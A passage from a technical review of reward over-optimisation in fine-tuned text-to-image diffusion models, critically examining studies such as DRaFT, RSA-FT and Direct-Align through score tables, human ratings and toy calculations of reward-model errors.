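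Rewarding prompt matching directly also causes problems. When Clark and colleagues trained on CLIP similarity alone, the CLIP score rose but image quality deteriorated after many training steps. Wang and colleagues mention that generators rewarded for rendering text produced less realistic images with unnaturally large text overlays.

### Artefacts

Artefacts are visible mistakes in an image, such as extra limbs. In one DRaFT experiment, the reward was higher for images that are hard to compress, and over-optimisation produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

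In January 2026, Hong and colleagues studied artefacts across several types of reward. They used reinforcement learning without reward gradients to train Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by denoising. Their results are therefore more relevant to the reward models than to direct reward fine-tuning. The rewards were HPS, the Grounding DINO object detector, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether images match their prompts (ORM), and a combination of HPS and the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

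HPS produced vivid, over-saturated scenes, while the detector and ORM produced simpler pictures with one central object. Structural artefacts appeared under all four rewards, including distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Such artefacts are unsurprising with the detector, because it checks whether an object is present and may well recognise a warped racket as a racket. Of the 202 pairs of clean and defective images described earlier, the detector scored both images the same in 143 pairs and ORM in 149.

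Hong and colleagues conclude that artefacts are a universal form of reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their main table of sample images omits the untrained model, so readers cannot tell how many of the defects were there before training. The score from the artefact detector they built did not meaningfully improve under any of the four rewards, which shows that training failed to remove artefacts but not that it added them.

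Realism ratings from GPT-4o, a vision-language model, are also mixed. For the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, realism rose under every reward, for example from 0.355 to 0.452 with HPS. For the seven-billion-parameter version, realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS and to 0.517 with the detector, but rose slightly with ORM and with the combination. These results suggest that none of these rewards reliably penalises artefacts.

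### Cross-reward evaluation

The cheapest check for over-optimisation is to train on one reward model and score the results with another. Each score again splits into true preference and error: r_A = r* + e_A and r_B = r* + e_B. If training on A changes the average r* by Δr*, the average of the other score changes by

Δr_B = Δr* + Δe_B

If the two reward models make unrelated errors, Δe_B should be close to zero, and the change in r_B measures how much the images improved. If they make similar errors, r_B also rises when the generator exploits A's mistakes, so the check overstates the improvement.

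Clark and colleagues provide an example on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All the scores below come from HPSv2.

| Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | 0.2695 | – |
| PickScore, DRaFT-1 | HPDv2 | 0.2875 | 0.0180 |
| HPSv2, DRaFT-1 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3332 | 0.0637 |
| HPSv2, DRaFT-1 | HPDv2 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |

Training on different prompts preserved 83% of the gain, but training with a different reward preserved only 23%. DRaFT-LV beat DRaFT-1 when both were trained on HPSv2, but this advantage did not transfer to training on PickScore, where DRaFT-LV reached only 0.2870.

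Clark and colleagues describe transfer across rewards as fairly good, and 0.2875 is higher than the score of any model without reward fine-tuning in their comparison. But HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the same version of CLIP, OpenCLIP-H, so they plausibly share errors, and part of the 0.0180 may come from those errors. The other 77% is not necessarily all reward hacking, because some of it could reflect real preferences that HPSv2 captures and PickScore does not.

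A cross-check can also come too early to reveal over-optimisation. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the CLIP score was up 3.4% after 200 steps and HPS was down by less than 0.1%. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3% and HPS was down 2.8%.

### Averages and automatic inspectors

An average score can hide damage to many individual images, so Ba and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original, prompt by prompt. The model trained on HPS alone produced the image with the higher HPS score for 88.3% of prompts. Its image had the higher CLIP score for only 37.1% of prompts, even though the average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.350.

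The average CLIP score rose by 0.013 to 0.018 for every fine-tuned model in the table, including many that lost on most prompts. A few large gains could outweigh many small losses, but such a uniform rise suggests that the original model's score may come from a different set-up, so the win rates are safer evidence.

Ba and colleagues also propose two measures that combine several rewards. The joint domination rate is the share of images that score higher than the original model's on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every reward. With four unrelated rewards and no real change in the model, each rate would be about 6%. Training on HPS alone gave a joint domination rate of 8.0% and a joint collapse rate of 3.1%.

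The collapse rate is a poor detector of hacking against a single reward, because an image counts as collapsed only if all four scores fall, and exploiting HPS raises one of them. Since 88.3% of the images had a higher HPS score than before, at most 11.7% could count as collapsed, however bad they looked. The collapse rate was much higher than for HPS, at 10.2%, for a reward called ICT, whose visible damage Ba and colleagues describe as the mildest. The domination rate is more useful, but it still depends on the rewards having different errors.

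A vision-language model can also inspect the images. Ba and colleagues give GPT-4o examples and written descriptions of how images break down under each reward, and ask it to look for the same signs during training. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. That figure does not separate missed damage from false alarms, and a model given only known examples may overlook a new kind of failure.

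Tracing damage to a particular reward is harder still, even for people. In one example, human experts attributed hacking to HPS from step 200 onwards, but the average HPS score for that prompt fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, whereas hacking HPS would be expected to raise it.

### What human raters found

The most direct test is to ask people, which Shen and colleagues did in 2025 for several methods applied to FLUX.1-dev, including ReFL, DRaFT-LV and the policy-gradient method DanceGRPO. All the methods used HPSv2.1 as the reward and prompts from HPDv2. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so weak results for those two could partly reflect their code or settings. For DanceGRPO, they followed its official configuration for FLUX.

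The study used 500 prompts, 125 from each of the four categories in the HPDv2 benchmark. Three experts trained the ten annotators and helped with quality control. Five annotators rated each prompt's images as Excellent, Good, Pass or Fail on text-image alignment, realism and artefacts, detail, and aesthetic quality. The last three rows of the table give the percentage of ratings that were Excellent.

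| | FLUX.1-dev | ReFL | DRaFT-LV | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.297 |
| PickScore | 22.671 | 22.975 | 22.932 | 22.803 |
| ImageReward | 1.115 | 1.195 | 1.178 | 1.218 |
| Aesthetic predictor 2.5 | 5.867 | 5.903 | 5.729 | 6.022 |
| GenEval (prompt matching) | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.585 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.292 | 4.299 | 4.236 | 4.353 |
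| Excellent for realism | 8.2 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Excellent for aesthetics | 9.8 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Excellent overall | 5.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

ReFL raised HPS from 0.289 to 0.298, while the share of images rated Excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. Cross-reward evaluation would have missed this decline, because PickScore, the aesthetic score and even ImageReward, which has a different underlying network, all rose as well. DeQA, a model trained to rate image quality, also rose slightly for ReFL and more clearly for DanceGRPO. In the artefact test by Hong and colleagues, DeQA scored the clean image higher in only 51% of pairs, which may explain why it was little help here.

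GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, was the only automatic score to fall for all three methods. However, the scores did not match how poorly people rated each method. DanceGRPO had by far the lowest GenEval score, but ReFL had the fewest Excellent ratings.

The human ratings should be interpreted cautiously because few images earned the top rating. With one image per prompt and five ratings per image, each model would have received 2,500 ratings. About 133 of these were Excellent overall for FLUX.1-dev, and about 78 for ReFL. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 percentage points if all the ratings are independent, and about 1.3 if the five raters of each image always agree. ReFL's drop of 2.2 points is probably real. DanceGRPO's drop of 1.6 is less certain, and DRaFT-LV's drop of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

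Shen and colleagues write that the methods that optimise directly for reward were less realistic than the original model, but DRaFT-LV scored 8.3% on realism against the original's 8.2%. This result also fits poorly with the idea that the last steps are the most dangerous to train, because DRaFT-LV trains only the final step and did the least damage of the three methods. However, the ranking is weak evidence because the code and settings differed.

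The table reports only the top level of the scale, so it does not show whether a method that lost Excellent ratings also produced fewer failures. "Overall" was not one of the four qualities that the annotators rated, and Shen and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at it. Ratings of individual images also cannot reveal a loss of diversity.

DanceGRPO never uses the reward's gradient, but its realism fell the most of the three, from 8.2% to 5.3%. Shen and colleagues found excessive gloss and bright outlines around objects in its images. Avoiding the gradient did not prevent a drift in style when the reward model stayed the same.

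## Why following the reward gradient exploits the reward model's errors

Although reward hacking does not require a reward gradient, a gradient can make it easier, because it points wherever the score rises fastest, whether or not people would notice the change. Splitting the reward into true preference and error, as before, splits its gradient in the same way:

∇_x r = ∇_x r* + ∇_x e

The reward model's error influences an update through how sharply it changes from image to image, not through its size. An error close to zero for almost every image can still dominate the gradient if it changes sharply between nearly identical images.

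A change to the pixels that is too small to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and attackers often make one by taking a small step along the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) argues that reward hacking is the same type of attack. Direct reward fine-tuning also follows a pixel gradient, but it changes the image by updating the diffusion model's weights. The paper cites earlier work that used a classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model's sampling. Ordinary classifiers made the images worse, and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples reduced the problem.

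### How invisible changes add up

A toy reward shows how large the effect can be. Take an image with 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and let

r(x) = r*(x) + Σ_i a sin(ωx_i), with a = 0.01 and ω = 1000

No pixel can add more than 0.01 to the score. In an ordinary image the sines are positive about as often as they are negative, so the error term stays near 0. But each sine repeats every time its pixel changes by 2π/ω, about 0.006, so every pixel is within π/ω, about 0.003, of a peak. If every pixel moves to its nearest peak, the error term rises from near 0 to 100. Nobody could see the difference, because each pixel changes by less than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is 1/255, or about 0.004.

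The gradient points toward these peaks. The error's derivative with respect to one pixel is aω cos(ωx_i), which can be as large as 10. A real improvement that adds one point to r* when each of 10,000 pixels changes by 0.1 has a derivative of only 0.001 per pixel, 10,000 times smaller. Gradient ascent would therefore increase the sine terms first and do little to improve the image.

Real reward models take in hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so many tiny effects can add up, as they do in a sum of sines. This might also be why Clark and colleagues could not reuse one pixel gradient in DRaFT-LV, although they did not measure how quickly the gradient changes.

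### Measuring sharpness

Kim and Sim measure how far the score can fall when an image changes slightly:

S_1 = E[ r(x) − min_{‖ε‖<ρ} r(x + ε) ]

Here ε is a change to the image and ρ is the largest allowed size of that change. Searching every possible ε would be too slow, so they take one step of length ρ directly downhill:

S_1 ≈ E[ r(x) − r(x − ρ ∇_x r / ‖∇_x r‖) ]

They call a reward "sharp" where S_1 is large and "flat" where S_1 is small, and they expect the reward model to match human preference best in the flat regions.

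For small ρ, the drop is close to ρ‖∇_x r‖, so S_1 mainly measures steepness. It does not distinguish the spikes of the toy example from a long, steep slope. A reward model whose score rose quickly as the image's colours became brighter would also have a high S_1.

To test their hypothesis, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked the reward's sharpness, S_1, during training. They used PickScore and ImageReward as proxies for human preference. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669, so the images tended to score worse on both when the training reward was sharper.

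This evidence is weaker than it looks because both correlations come from a single training run. Any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during training will have a strong negative correlation, even if neither affects the other. The number of training steps might predict PickScore just as well as S_1 does. One could rule this out by correlating the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the values themselves, or by checking whether sharper images from the same checkpoint score worse. Kim and Sim report neither analysis.

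Two other details weaken the result. Kim and Sim chose the one-step version of S_1 over multi-step versions partly because it correlated best with generalisation, which biases the reported correlation upwards. The correlation is also lower for ImageReward, which is the more independent test because PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on the same CLIP model.

### Climbing from a worse starting point

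A better test is to make the reward flatter and see whether the images improve. The obvious way is to retrain the reward model to resist adversarial examples, but Kim and Sim consider this impractical because it would take a more expressive network and extensive labelled data. Their method, RSA-FT (reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning), leaves the reward model unchanged and replaces each score with the lowest score nearby:

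r̃(x, c) = min_{‖δ‖<ρ} r(x + δ, c)

An image on a narrow spike gets a low r̃, because a small change is enough to fall off. An image on a broad plateau keeps most of its score. Each training update approximates this minimum as follows:

1. Generate an image x_0 with the current weights θ, score it, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to both the image and the weights.
2. Choose a small change to the image that lowers the score: δ = −ρ ∇_x r / ‖∇_x r‖.
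3. Choose a small change to the weights that also lowers it: ε = −ρ_w ∇_θ r / ‖∇_θ r‖.
4. Generate the image again from the same noise with the weights θ + ε, add δ to it, and compute the gradient of r(x_0(x_T, c; θ + ε) + δ, c) with respect to the weights, treating ε as a constant.
5. Go back to the original weights θ and move them along this new gradient.

The change to the image comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on the inputs near each example that give the highest loss. The change to the weights comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a 2020 technique for finding weights whose loss stays low under small changes.

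A Taylor expansion shows what the image change does. For small ρ, the gradient at the shifted image is approximately

∇_x r(x + δ) ≈ ∇_x ( r(x) − ρ‖∇_x r(x)‖ )

so training still raises the reward but pays a penalty for steepness. The weight change works differently. Adding δ can produce any pixel pattern, including ones that the diffusion model would never draw, but changing the weights only produces images that the model can generate. It therefore checks whether the score survives small changes in what the model draws.

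Kim and Sim give no training times, but RSA-FT's extra computation can be roughly estimated from its algorithm. Changing only the image requires one more evaluation of the reward model and its gradient, which takes little computation compared with 50 denoising steps. Changing the weights requires generating the image again, which roughly doubles the computation if the whole chain is repeated. With DRaFT-1, a developer could instead save the input to the last step and repeat only that step. Kim and Sim kept each method's original number of training iterations, so RSA-FT may have used up to twice as much computation as the methods it was compared with.

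### Results of RSA-FT

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to several existing methods, always with HPSv2 as the training reward. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. The first three sets of results below are for the HPDv2 test prompts, but they do not name the prompts for FLUX.1-dev. Each cell gives the score without RSA-FT and then with it.

| Base model | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
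|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | no fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| SDXL | no fine-tuning | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
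| | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| SD 3 | no fine-tuning | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |
| FLUX.1-dev | no fine-tuning | 29.76 | 22.51 | 0.906 |
| | ReFL | 30.16 → 30.32 | 22.57 → 22.64 | 0.913 → 0.932 |
| | DRTune | 29.99 → 30.25 | 22.59 → 22.67 | 0.926 → 0.961 |

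The ImageReward figures for ReFL and DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from the paper's ablation because its main results contain apparent misprints. For example, the main results list 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT, but the text gives 0.903. It is also unclear which variant the DRaFT row reports, because Kim and Sim label it DRaFT-LV in their results but describe DRaFT-K with K = 1 in their methods.

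All three scores, including the training reward HPSv2.1, rose with RSA-FT in all ten comparisons. A method that only limited reward hacking would more likely lower the training reward, or at least slow its rise, so RSA-FT also seems to help the optimiser. The clearest case is AlignProp, which gained only 1.36 points of HPSv2.1 over the original model without RSA-FT and 8.45 with it. Here RSA-FT seems to have helped a run that was barely training, more than it prevented over-optimisation.

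Dividing the PickScore gain by the HPSv2.1 gain gives a fairer test of reward hacking, because it measures how much PickScore rises for each unit of increase in the training reward. The ratio improved in eight of the ten comparisons, and the exceptions were DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL and DRTune had pushed PickScore slightly below the original model's score, and RSA-FT only restored it to that level. Many of these differences are small, and Kim and Sim report no repeated runs.

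RSA-FT also helped when Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2 and PickScore together, with or without the aesthetic predictor. The ImageReward score, which they did not train on, rose in all four comparisons. For DRTune with all three rewards, it rose from 1.192 to 1.268.

### Which perturbation helps

The ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 tried each change separately. These are the PickScore results:

| Method | Neither | Image only | Weights only | Both |
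|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 20.67 | 20.82 | 20.78 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 20.35 | 21.22 | 21.43 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 21.96 | 22.01 | 22.01 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 21.91 | 21.83 | 21.83 | 21.92 |

Kim and Sim write that each change consistently improves every score, but for DRTune either change alone lowered PickScore, and changing only the weights also lowered HPSv2.1. Making both changes gave the best result for all four methods, though for DRTune the gain over making neither was only 0.01.

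Even the advantage of using both changes is doubtful on Stable Diffusion 3. In a separate search for the best ρ_w, DRTune scored 32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore with only the weight change, compared with 31.86 and 22.41 with both. ImageReward was slightly higher with both, at 1.212 against 1.207.

Kim and Sim tried change sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 worked best for both the image and the weights. With an image change of 0.1, PickScore fell to 22.245, below the 22.33 that DRTune reached without RSA-FT. They chose these sizes using scores on the HPDv2 test set, so their results on that set may be slightly optimistic.

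Kim and Sim also ran a small human study on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Seventeen people compared images from ReFL and DRTune with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the RSA-FT versions for visual quality in 57.2% to 65.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and method, and for matching the prompt in 56.9% to 67.9%. Kim and Sim acknowledge that 17 evaluators are too few for firm conclusions. The study also left out images from the original models, so it cannot show whether people preferred the fine-tuned images to those.

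### Hacks that people can see

Most of the damage reported in fine-tuned image models is easy to see, whereas adversarial perturbations are usually invisible. The strong colours that come from optimising against HPSv2 change the whole picture. This suggests that reward models also have a second kind of error, learned bias. A learned bias is a preference that the reward model acquired from its training data and that people either do not share or share only up to a point. If people tend to choose the more colourful of two rather dull images, for example, a reward model can learn that more colour is always better, even if no one ever compared a colourful image with a garish one.

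Clark and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model to fool a network can change its images visibly. They gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "bear", "dog" and "mouse" and rewarded it when a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the result a cat. The fine-tuned model gave the animals cat-like textures and left their shapes mostly unchanged. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's known tendency to rely on texture more than shape, so the fine-tuning exploited a bias that the classifier had learned. They show only example images, though, and did not check whether the model had also hidden a faint pattern in the pixels that helped fool the classifier.

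There are good reasons to expect visible changes from fine-tuning. An attacker who edits pixels directly can move each one along its own gradient. Fine-tuning can only change the weights, and a small update changes the image by

Δx_0 ≈ η J Jᵀ ∇_x r, with J = ∂x_0/∂θ

The matrix J Jᵀ acts as a filter. It keeps patterns that the model can easily produce and weakens those it cannot.

The same weights also have to work for every image. In the toy example, the direction in which a pixel should move depends on its exact value, so adding one fixed pattern to all images would gain nothing on average, and the model would have to calculate a different pattern for each image. A preference for brightness is much easier to exploit because the same change raises the score of every image. Invisible patterns are still possible in practice, since researchers have found single perturbations that fool a classifier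 on many images.

A learned bias should also produce the same look across different subjects. Clark and colleagues saw this in a model they trained on HPSv2 with only 45 animal names, which applied its new style to many other subjects.

Ba and colleagues blame weak reward models for much of the visible damage. In their view, a model that predicts human choices poorly is more likely to overvalue superficial features that accompanied good images in its training data. They measured accuracy on two sets of human preferences and found 60.3% for CLIP, 72.9% for HPS, 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. ICT and HP are reward models from their own earlier work. When they trained on all four together, GPT-4o checked the images every 100 steps and removed any reward that seemed to cause damage. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and kept the more accurate ICT and HP.

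This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence covers only four reward models, and one of the two test sets came from the earlier paper that introduced ICT and HP. These two stronger models also had characteristic failures. HP led to edge artefacts and over-saturated colour transitions, and ICT led to overly smooth images with little depth.

A reward model's accuracy is also separate from its sensitivity to small changes in the image. A model can predict people's choices between ordinary images very well and still change its score sharply when a few pixels change slightly, as accurate classifiers do. Even a perfectly smooth score can be a poor predictor of what people prefer.

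### What smoothing can remove

The toy example makes it possible to work out which errors smoothing removes. Add a learned bias to the same reward, a preference for brightness equal to 20 times the average pixel value. Making the whole image brighter by 0.1 then raises the score by 2 points. Now replace the score with its average over many copies of the image, each with a little random noise of standard deviation s added to every pixel. The sine terms shrink by a factor of

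exp(−ω²s²/2)

With s = 0.003, the factor is about 0.01, so invisible changes can add only about 1 point instead of 100. The brightness bias does not change, because the noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, and the effects cancel.

Taking the lowest nearby score, as RSA-FT does in principle, gives the same result. If every pixel can move by 0.003, a total distance of about 0.31 over 10,000 pixels, then every image has a neighbour in which all the sines are at their lowest point. The error becomes −100 everywhere, so its gradient is zero. The brightness bias drops by about 0.06 for every image, which leaves its gradient unchanged. Smoothing can therefore remove adversarial errors, but not a bias that extends over a much larger distance than ρ.

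This also depends on ρ being large enough. At a distance of 0.01 instead of 0.31, an image at the top of all the sine peaks would lose only about 0.5 of its 100 extra points. Kim and Sim use ρ = 0.01. If their formula applies as written to a 512 × 512 colour image, it changes each pixel value by about 0.00001 on average, or roughly 0.3% of one brightness level. Either their code scales the change differently, or it smooths the reward only over very small distances. In the second case, it is hard to explain how the image change alone raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score from 25.12 to 30.98.

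Changing the weights may have a wider effect, since a small weight change can alter the whole picture in a coordinated way. It could flatten a narrow peak in the score for a particular style. But if the score keeps rising as the colours get stronger, a weight change won't remove that slope. Smoothing also can't add a preference that the reward model lacks, such as a dislike of extra limbs, which HPS doesn't have.

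PickScore and ImageReward may share HPSv2's learned biases, so the RSA-FT results do not show that those biases went away. Kim and Sim also measured how far the images moved from those of the original model, using FID, which compares the image features of two collections and is higher when they differ more. RSA-FT lowered FID from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. If smoothing reliably prevented drifts in style, both should have fallen.

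A more direct test would be to add faint noise to images from an over-optimised model, or compress them slightly, and score them again. Any extra reward from adversarial patterns should mostly vanish, while extra reward from a learned bias should remain. Kim and Sim do not report this test, so the share of reward hacking that RSA-FT could remove is still unknown.

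## Why late denoising steps are especially exposed

A reward model's bias towards strong colours or smooth surfaces does harm only when training can change those features, and an image gets its final colours and surfaces in the late denoising steps. The usual explanation of why training on those steps leads to reward hacking combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
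|---|---|
| Early steps settle the layout, late steps the texture and colour | observed on several models |
| A late step can change the image only slightly | follows from the sampling formula |
| The reward gradient is most usable late in the chain | measured |
| Small late changes exploit errors more than they improve the image | inferred |
| Training only the late steps leads to more visible hacking | measured in one direct experiment |

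### From layout to texture

Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, but most of the contrast in an image lies in its large shapes. Adding noise therefore hides the grain of a wooden table long before it hides the table. Generation reverses this process, so the table appears before its grain.

The mixing formula makes this more exact. Suppose that a pattern has strength A in the clean image, measured against noise of strength 1. In the noisy state x_t, the pattern has strength α_t A and the noise has strength σ_t, so the pattern stands out roughly when

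A > σ_t / α_t

A large shape covers thousands of pixels, whose small contributions add up while the noise in them mostly cancels. If its A is 10, it stands out once σ_t drops below 0.995. A faint texture with A = 0.1 stands out only once σ_t drops below about 0.1. Until a pattern stands out, the network has to predict it from the prompt and from whatever is already visible. The network therefore settles the large shapes first and fits the details to them.

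Measurements on real models broadly agree. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed one-step predictions along the chain and scored each one for its reward and, using CLIP, for its match with the prompt. The CLIP score fluctuated at first and then settled, while the reward kept rising for longer before levelling off. By their criteria, the structure had settled by about step 5 on average and the reward by about step 32. In the analysis by Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, early steps recover the modes of the distribution, meaning the distinct kinds of image that a prompt allows, and later steps add fine detail.

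A calculation in *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts a number on how much remains undecided. If the values in a clean image are independent and Gaussian with variance s², the variance that remains once x_t is known is

Var(x_0 | x_t) = 1 / (1/s² + α_t²/σ_t²)

With s = 1 this is σ_t², so 99% of the original variance remains at σ_t = 0.995 and 1% at σ_t = 0.1. The values in a real image depend on one another, so its large shapes become certain sooner than this average suggests, and its textures later.

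### How far a late step can move the image

The factor σ_t/α_t, which magnifies errors in the noise estimate, also limits how much training can change the one-step prediction x̂_0 at each step. If fine-tuning changes the predicted noise by one unit while x_t stays the same, x̂_0 changes by −σ_t/α_t.

| σ_t | α_t | Change in x̂_0 per unit of predicted noise | Variance remaining, if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
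| 0.995 | 0.10 | −10 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | −2.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.58 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −0.10 | 1% |

A change of one unit is large, because it equals the standard deviation of the noise, but at σ_t = 0.1 it moves each value in the predicted image by only a tenth of the typical spread. That is enough to smooth a dog's fur, sharpen its outline or tint the whole scene. Moving the dog from left to right would take changes about as large as the spread, both where it was and where it ends up.

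Shen and colleagues list colour with texture among the high-frequency details that late steps refine, but a tint over the whole image is a low-frequency change. A late step can still add a faint tint because it is limited in how strongly it can change the image, not in the spatial scale of the change. This fits the damage that fine-tuned models show, which is often a colour cast or gloss over the whole image.

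The contrast between early and late steps is smaller in flow-matching models such as FLUX.1-dev, where the one-step prediction changes by −t for each unit change in predicted velocity. At t = 0.1 the factor is again 0.1, but at t = 0.995 it is about 1 instead of 10. The same change in the model's output therefore moves the one-step prediction about ten times as far at the early step as at the late one, compared with about a hundred times in the noise-predicting model.

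These factors describe a single jump to the finished image. In a full DDIM chain, each step moves only part of the way. If the later network outputs stay fixed, changing the predicted noise by one unit at step t changes the finished image by

−(σ_t/α_t − σ_{t−1}/α_{t−1})

These differences add up along the chain, so the steps from level t to the end have a combined direct effect of −σ_t/α_t. For a chain that starts at σ = 0.995, the steps after σ = 0.1 have about 1% of the total direct effect. The early steps have even more influence than this comparison suggests, because a change there also alters the input to every later network call. A slight shift in a faint blob can lead to a different object in the final image.

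### What a late gradient can still improve

The reward gradient is easiest to use near the end of the chain, where one-step predictions are sharp and the gradient passes through few Jacobians. But a clean gradient also carries the reward model's errors, and whether that leads to hacking depends on how much real improvement is still available. By the time the late steps begin, an awkward composition or a third arm is already in place, and small changes cannot fix it. They can make the colours more pleasing and the surfaces crisper, but these improvements soon run out. Further optimisation can then still raise the reward by exploiting the model's errors in scoring colour and surface.

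Suppose an image could gain 3 points of true preference, 2.5 from a better composition and 0.5 from a better finish, and that the reward model also overrates strong colours by up to 2 points. Training that can change only the finish can raise the score by 2.5 points, of which 0.5 (20%) is real. Training that can change everything can raise the score by 5 points, of which 3 (60%) are real. Giving training access to the early steps therefore adds real improvement, but it doesn't remove the 2 false points.

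This step in the explanation is an inference, because nobody can compute the gradient of true preference to compare with the gradient of the error. A second reward model could stand in for true preference. If the gradients of HPSv2 and ImageReward were less similar for late changes than for early ones, that would support the argument, although the two models may share some errors. None of the papers discussed here reports such a comparison.

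### Training on early, late or all noise levels

Shen and colleagues tested the claim with their own method, Direct-Align, which relies mostly on known noise and can therefore recover a clear image even from a heavily noised one. This gives the reward model a clear image to score when training early steps. They trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev on PickScore: one on the noisiest 25% of noise levels, one on the least noisy 25%, and one on the whole range. Direct-Align normally gives late steps less weight, but they turned off this weighting for the test.

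They then drew 200 prompts at random from the HPDv2 test set and showed annotators the three resulting images for each prompt. Annotators marked as hacked the image that was worst for oversaturation, excessive smoothness or lack of detail. A model's hacking rate is how often its image was marked. Shen and colleagues plot the rates and describe the result in words. Training only on late noise levels significantly increased hacking, which they attribute to PickScore's preference for smooth images. When training covered the whole range, the rate "remains considerable", which they attribute to the late levels still included. The model trained on early levels had the lowest rate.

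The explanation predicts this ordering, but the label makes the rates hard to interpret. According to the figure's caption, annotators selected one of the three images. If they always had to choose, the three rates would sum to 100%, and three equally damaged models would score about 33% each. A model whose image was second worst for every prompt would have a rate of zero. The question's wording seems to allow annotators to answer that no image was hacked. That would make the rates more informative, but a low rate would still only mean that another image looked worse. With one judgement per prompt, chance could separate two equally bad models by about 11 points.

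The annotators' instructions may also have favoured the early-trained model. Annotators were asked about saturation, smoothness and missing detail, which are the faults that late steps can most easily cause, but not about neglect of the prompt, odd layouts or a loss of variety, which are more likely in a model trained on early steps.

Another problem is that the three models may have reached different PickScores. Clark and colleagues found that gradients through the last few steps raise the reward fastest, so the late-trained model may have been further into over-optimisation when training stopped. Comparing the models at the same PickScore would separate the effect of noise level from the effect of speed, but Shen and colleagues do not describe such a comparison. The result also comes from a single reward and base model, tested by the laboratory that developed Direct-Align.

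Their other ablations support this. Removing early-step training from Direct-Align made the images less realistic and more prone to over-saturation and artefacts. Keeping the early steps but removing the late-step discount produced over-saturated images with unnatural-looking textures.

Their main human evaluation, described earlier, fits this account less well. Direct-Align did worse there than DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, although the two reached similar HPSv2.1 scores.

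| Method | Steps trained | HPSv2.1 | Excellent for realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| DRaFT-LV | the last | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | the full range, late steps discounted | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |

If late steps were the main source of damage, the opposite should have happened. The 2.4-point gap in realism is more than three standard errors if all the ratings are independent, but only about one and a half if the five raters of each image always agree. The methods differ in more than the steps they train, so this comparison cannot overturn the early/late experiment, but it does cast doubt on a simple rule such as "train earlier to avoid hacking". Kim and Sim's measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also cast doubt on that rule. DRTune also trains early steps, yet its images moved further from the original model's than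 ReFL's did.

### One set of weights for every step

Training only the last step still changes the others, because all steps share the same weights. To see where the changes take effect, Clark and colleagues started generation with the original Stable Diffusion weights and switched on a DRaFT-1 model's LoRA weights for the last M of 50 steps, with M ranging from 2 to 50.

The LoRA weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially. Two steps would have been enough if the model had learned only to retouch nearly finished images. Clark and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with the LoRA weights on for the first M steps and off for the rest, and found that using them early helped. Both findings come from looking at sample images, without scores or ratings.

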